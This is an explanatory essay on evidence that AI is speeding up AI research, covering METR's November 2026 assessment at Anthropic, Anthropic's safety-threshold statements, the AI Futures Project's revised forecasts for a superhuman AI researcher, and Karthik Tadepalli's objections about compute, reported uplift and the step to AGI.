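AI has improved greatly since then, but newer studies provide weaker evidence. METR (2026) reported in February that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

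METR (2026) also published a survey in May, in which the median participant said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. Participants estimated that AI made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and 2 times as valuable in March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they remembered the gap between how fast the developers in the trial felt they worked and how fast they actually worked.

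Poor surveys can also make AI look less useful than it is. Anthropic relied on a staff survey when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey was weak evidence for it. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

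### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Four of its researchers worked there and saw data that almost nobody outside the company had seen, including unreleased models' scores, the compute used in different kinds of training, past efficiency gains, staff surveys and code records. They also held about 15 interviews.

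METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, mainly concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. thezvi quotes the main conclusion in full in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

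The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its model Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of those models between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

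METR guesses, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. Progress also sped up around the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours, which fits with AI being a major cause. One Anthropic researcher told METR that the company had found promising directions only because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked.

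The most dramatic figure in the assessment comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service. Staff reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

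The public can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and, according to METR, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) also reports the criticism that METR can't act as a proper check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

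Toby Ord interprets the public scores differently. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic didn't redact. He may be right, but then outsiders have to trust METR's judgement about evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

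METR also lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. But further automation could make progress faster still. METR saw no significant bottleneck in compute, data or ideas for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in this finding, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the project.

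### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold close to what METR measured. The company crosses it when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic said the increase was less than twofold. According to Rodriguez, METR calculated a 1.97-fold increase from the company's private numbers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold.

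On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, in which Anthropic bases this claim on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably didn't meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible, but the filing is mostly a forecast, so it adds less to METR's measurement than it might seem to.

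On 5 November, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its speed of progress within weeks. At the end of the month, Dario Amodei wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor but might be able to soon. He also announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research to make models more capable, and had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company can verify either measure. If Anthropic keeps to them, they will slightly reduce how much AI speeds up its own development.

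### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has tried hardest to forecast dates from this feedback loop. In December 2025, it replaced the calculations behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, which simulates AI development step by step. In this model, the number of experiments a company can run depends on its compute for experiments and on coding by people and AI. Research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from the results, determines how much the company gains from each one. Those gains improve the company's methods, and better methods and more training compute produce AI that codes better and has better research taste.

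In April 2025, Eli Lifland's median forecast for a superhuman coder was 2030. That December, his median for the Automated Coder, a slightly easier milestone, was mid-2032. The date was later mainly because the new model used a smaller estimate of how much AI would speed up research before full automation. By the spring of 2026, his median for the Automated Coder was mid-2030. In August 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's most aggressive forecaster, gave a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) would arrive before 2029.

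The group also has a much simpler model, which extrapolates uplift directly. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the model tracks the uplift minus 1 and assumes that this doubles every *d* months. The time it takes to go from an uplift of *u* to an uplift of *v* is

*T* = *d* × log₂((*v* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

For uplift to rise from 2 to 20, the extra uplift (the amount above 1) has to grow from 1 to 19, or 4.2 doublings. That would take about 21 months with a doubling time of five months, or 34 months with a doubling time of eight.

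The starting point matters just as much, and people disagree about it. If Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive, the extra uplift would already be 11, and the company would reach the target in four months.

METR's assessment shocked the group. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone is making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which puts Anthropic about five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The group responded with several new estimates of when SAR will arrive.

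| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift for each point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
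| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

All the forecasters in the group now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028, again assuming no large deliberate slowdown.

Most of the methods use data from Anthropic, and several depend on the same recent acceleration, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Davidson's model gives a date in 2027 only if AI progress can keep accelerating without more compute. Davidson thinks either outcome is plausible, and is less confident than the group seems to be.

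To get the February 2027 date, the group ran its model with many different settings and kept the runs in which AI had sped up progress by 1.7 times by November 2026. This is a sensible way to learn from new evidence if the model is sound. But the evidence was so unlikely under this model that the model itself may be wrong, and choosing among its runs can't correct that. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the runs to match a speed-up of 1.2 times in May, the predicted date moved later.

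The 1.7 figure also depends on METR's central estimates. If Anthropic's progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.24. That would be within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that Greenblatt had expected for 2026, and would give much less reason to change the forecast dates.

Others also shortened their timelines, though not always by as much. Greenblatt called the METR assessment a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years, and Shlegeris now gives about a one-in-three chance of it within a year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people treat superintelligence that year as the default.

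### Tadepalli's objections

According to Rodriguez, the economist Karthik Tadepalli checked METR's result against public data expecting to cast doubt on it, but the data convinced him. By late November, he thought people had concluded too much from it. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) still accepts that Anthropic has sped up, but doubts that AI is the main cause or that superintelligence will soon follow.

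His first doubt is that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but not faster growth in experimental compute, which researchers use to test ideas. If Anthropic had twice the experimental compute expected from its earlier trend, Greenblatt's formula implies that overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast, with no change in uplift. Tadepalli thinks such extra growth is extremely likely, because a company whose researchers become more productive should give them more compute.

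Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. In the first half of 2026, its spending on research and development compute ran at nearly three times the 2025 rate. But not all of that money went to experiments, and outsiders don't know how fast experimental compute was growing before. Davidson had argued that METR's result strengthens the case for an intelligence explosion unless hiring or experimental compute also grew much faster, and Tadepalli thinks experimental compute did.

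Someone defending METR's estimate could answer that AI indirectly caused some of the extra experiments, if Anthropic bought more compute because AI made its researchers better at using it. Forecasts still need to separate the gains from better AI from the gains from more compute, because better AI can be copied across the company at once, whereas experimental compute can't keep growing above its trend without more chips and money.

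Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. He had earlier shown that a sevenfold uplift could explain most of the acceleration, but he now thinks that figure is far too high. In his calculation, the value of a team grows only with the square root of its size, because people working in parallel duplicate and delay each other's work. A researcher who works seven times as fast is therefore worth 49 ordinary ones. If the uplift were really sevenfold, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, to giving up its best AI. He doubts that its researchers would agree to either trade.

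OpenAI's survey asked its researchers how much headcount or compute they would give up to use the best current AI instead of the company's older model GPT-5.2. The median answers were 40% of headcount and 30% of the team's compute. By the same calculation, both answers imply an uplift of only about 1.3, which would speed up overall progress by 10% to 12%. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be larger, but not by much.

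The OpenAI survey probably does understate uplift, because it compares new AI with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made researchers 1.5 times as fast, they would now be nearly twice as fast as they would be without AI. The comparison is still relevant because GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025, and METR was also measuring how much progress had accelerated since late 2025. A bigger problem is that the survey covers a different company, whose agents may help less than Anthropic's. Respondents may also be reluctant to trade away colleagues, even hypothetically.

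Kwa's uplift estimate of 2.5 is a useful check because it is based on how much code Anthropic produced, not on how fast people felt they were working. In Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes research about 1.65 times as fast. If methods account for half to two thirds of progress, overall progress would be 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. That is close to Ord's figure and much more than Tadepalli's reading of the OpenAI survey implies, but well short of a doubling. Kwa used data from the spring, so internal models that Anthropic trained later could have raised the uplift.

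The disagreement about uplift has a large effect on forecast dates. In the AI Futures Project's simple model, uplift takes 30 months to rise from 1.3 to 20, but four months to rise from 12 to 20.

Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind as evidence that AI's help with research has not become decisive, since a company with weaker AI should otherwise have fallen further behind. Many people, including him, had stopped counting DeepMind among the leading companies because they thought OpenAI and Anthropic had better internal models for research. Its newest Gemini models have since caught up on public benchmarks, though its own figures on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic. He accepts that DeepMind may still trail in unreleased models.

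### From automated AI research to AGI

Tadepalli's most important objection for AGI is that METR studied the automation of AI research, while the AI Futures Project also forecasts TED-AI, which requires AI to match top experts in virtually every cognitive field. This objection would hold even if every number METR published were right. In the group's model, progress from SAR to TED-AI comes mostly from more AI research. People with later timelines often expect a delay at this stage because AI also needs data and experience from other fields.

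An automated AI researcher could invent a better way to train models and still lack the records needed to teach them some kinds of judgment. A building inspector, for example, learns which cracks matter partly by finding out, sometimes years later, which houses had problems. The automated researcher might make up for missing records by inventing models that learn from far fewer examples, as people do. METR's assessment measured progress on well-specified tasks, so it offers little evidence on whether that will happen. Tadepalli finds a bottleneck on less clearly defined tasks plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to take a firm position.

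A forecaster can accept that AI is speeding up research today and still expect full automation late, as Ege Erdil does with his median of 2040. A date like his follows if the speed-up stops growing. Suppose full automation would take another 28 years at the old pace of progress. At a steady double pace, it would take 14 years and arrive in 2040. If the speed-up instead grew from two to ten over the next two years and then stayed there, full automation would arrive in the autumn of 2030. The 28 years and the tenfold speed-up are invented, but both forecasts start from the same present pace, so METR's estimate of that pace can't show which is right. METR thinks the speed-up itself may be increasing, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several bottlenecks that could stop the increase.
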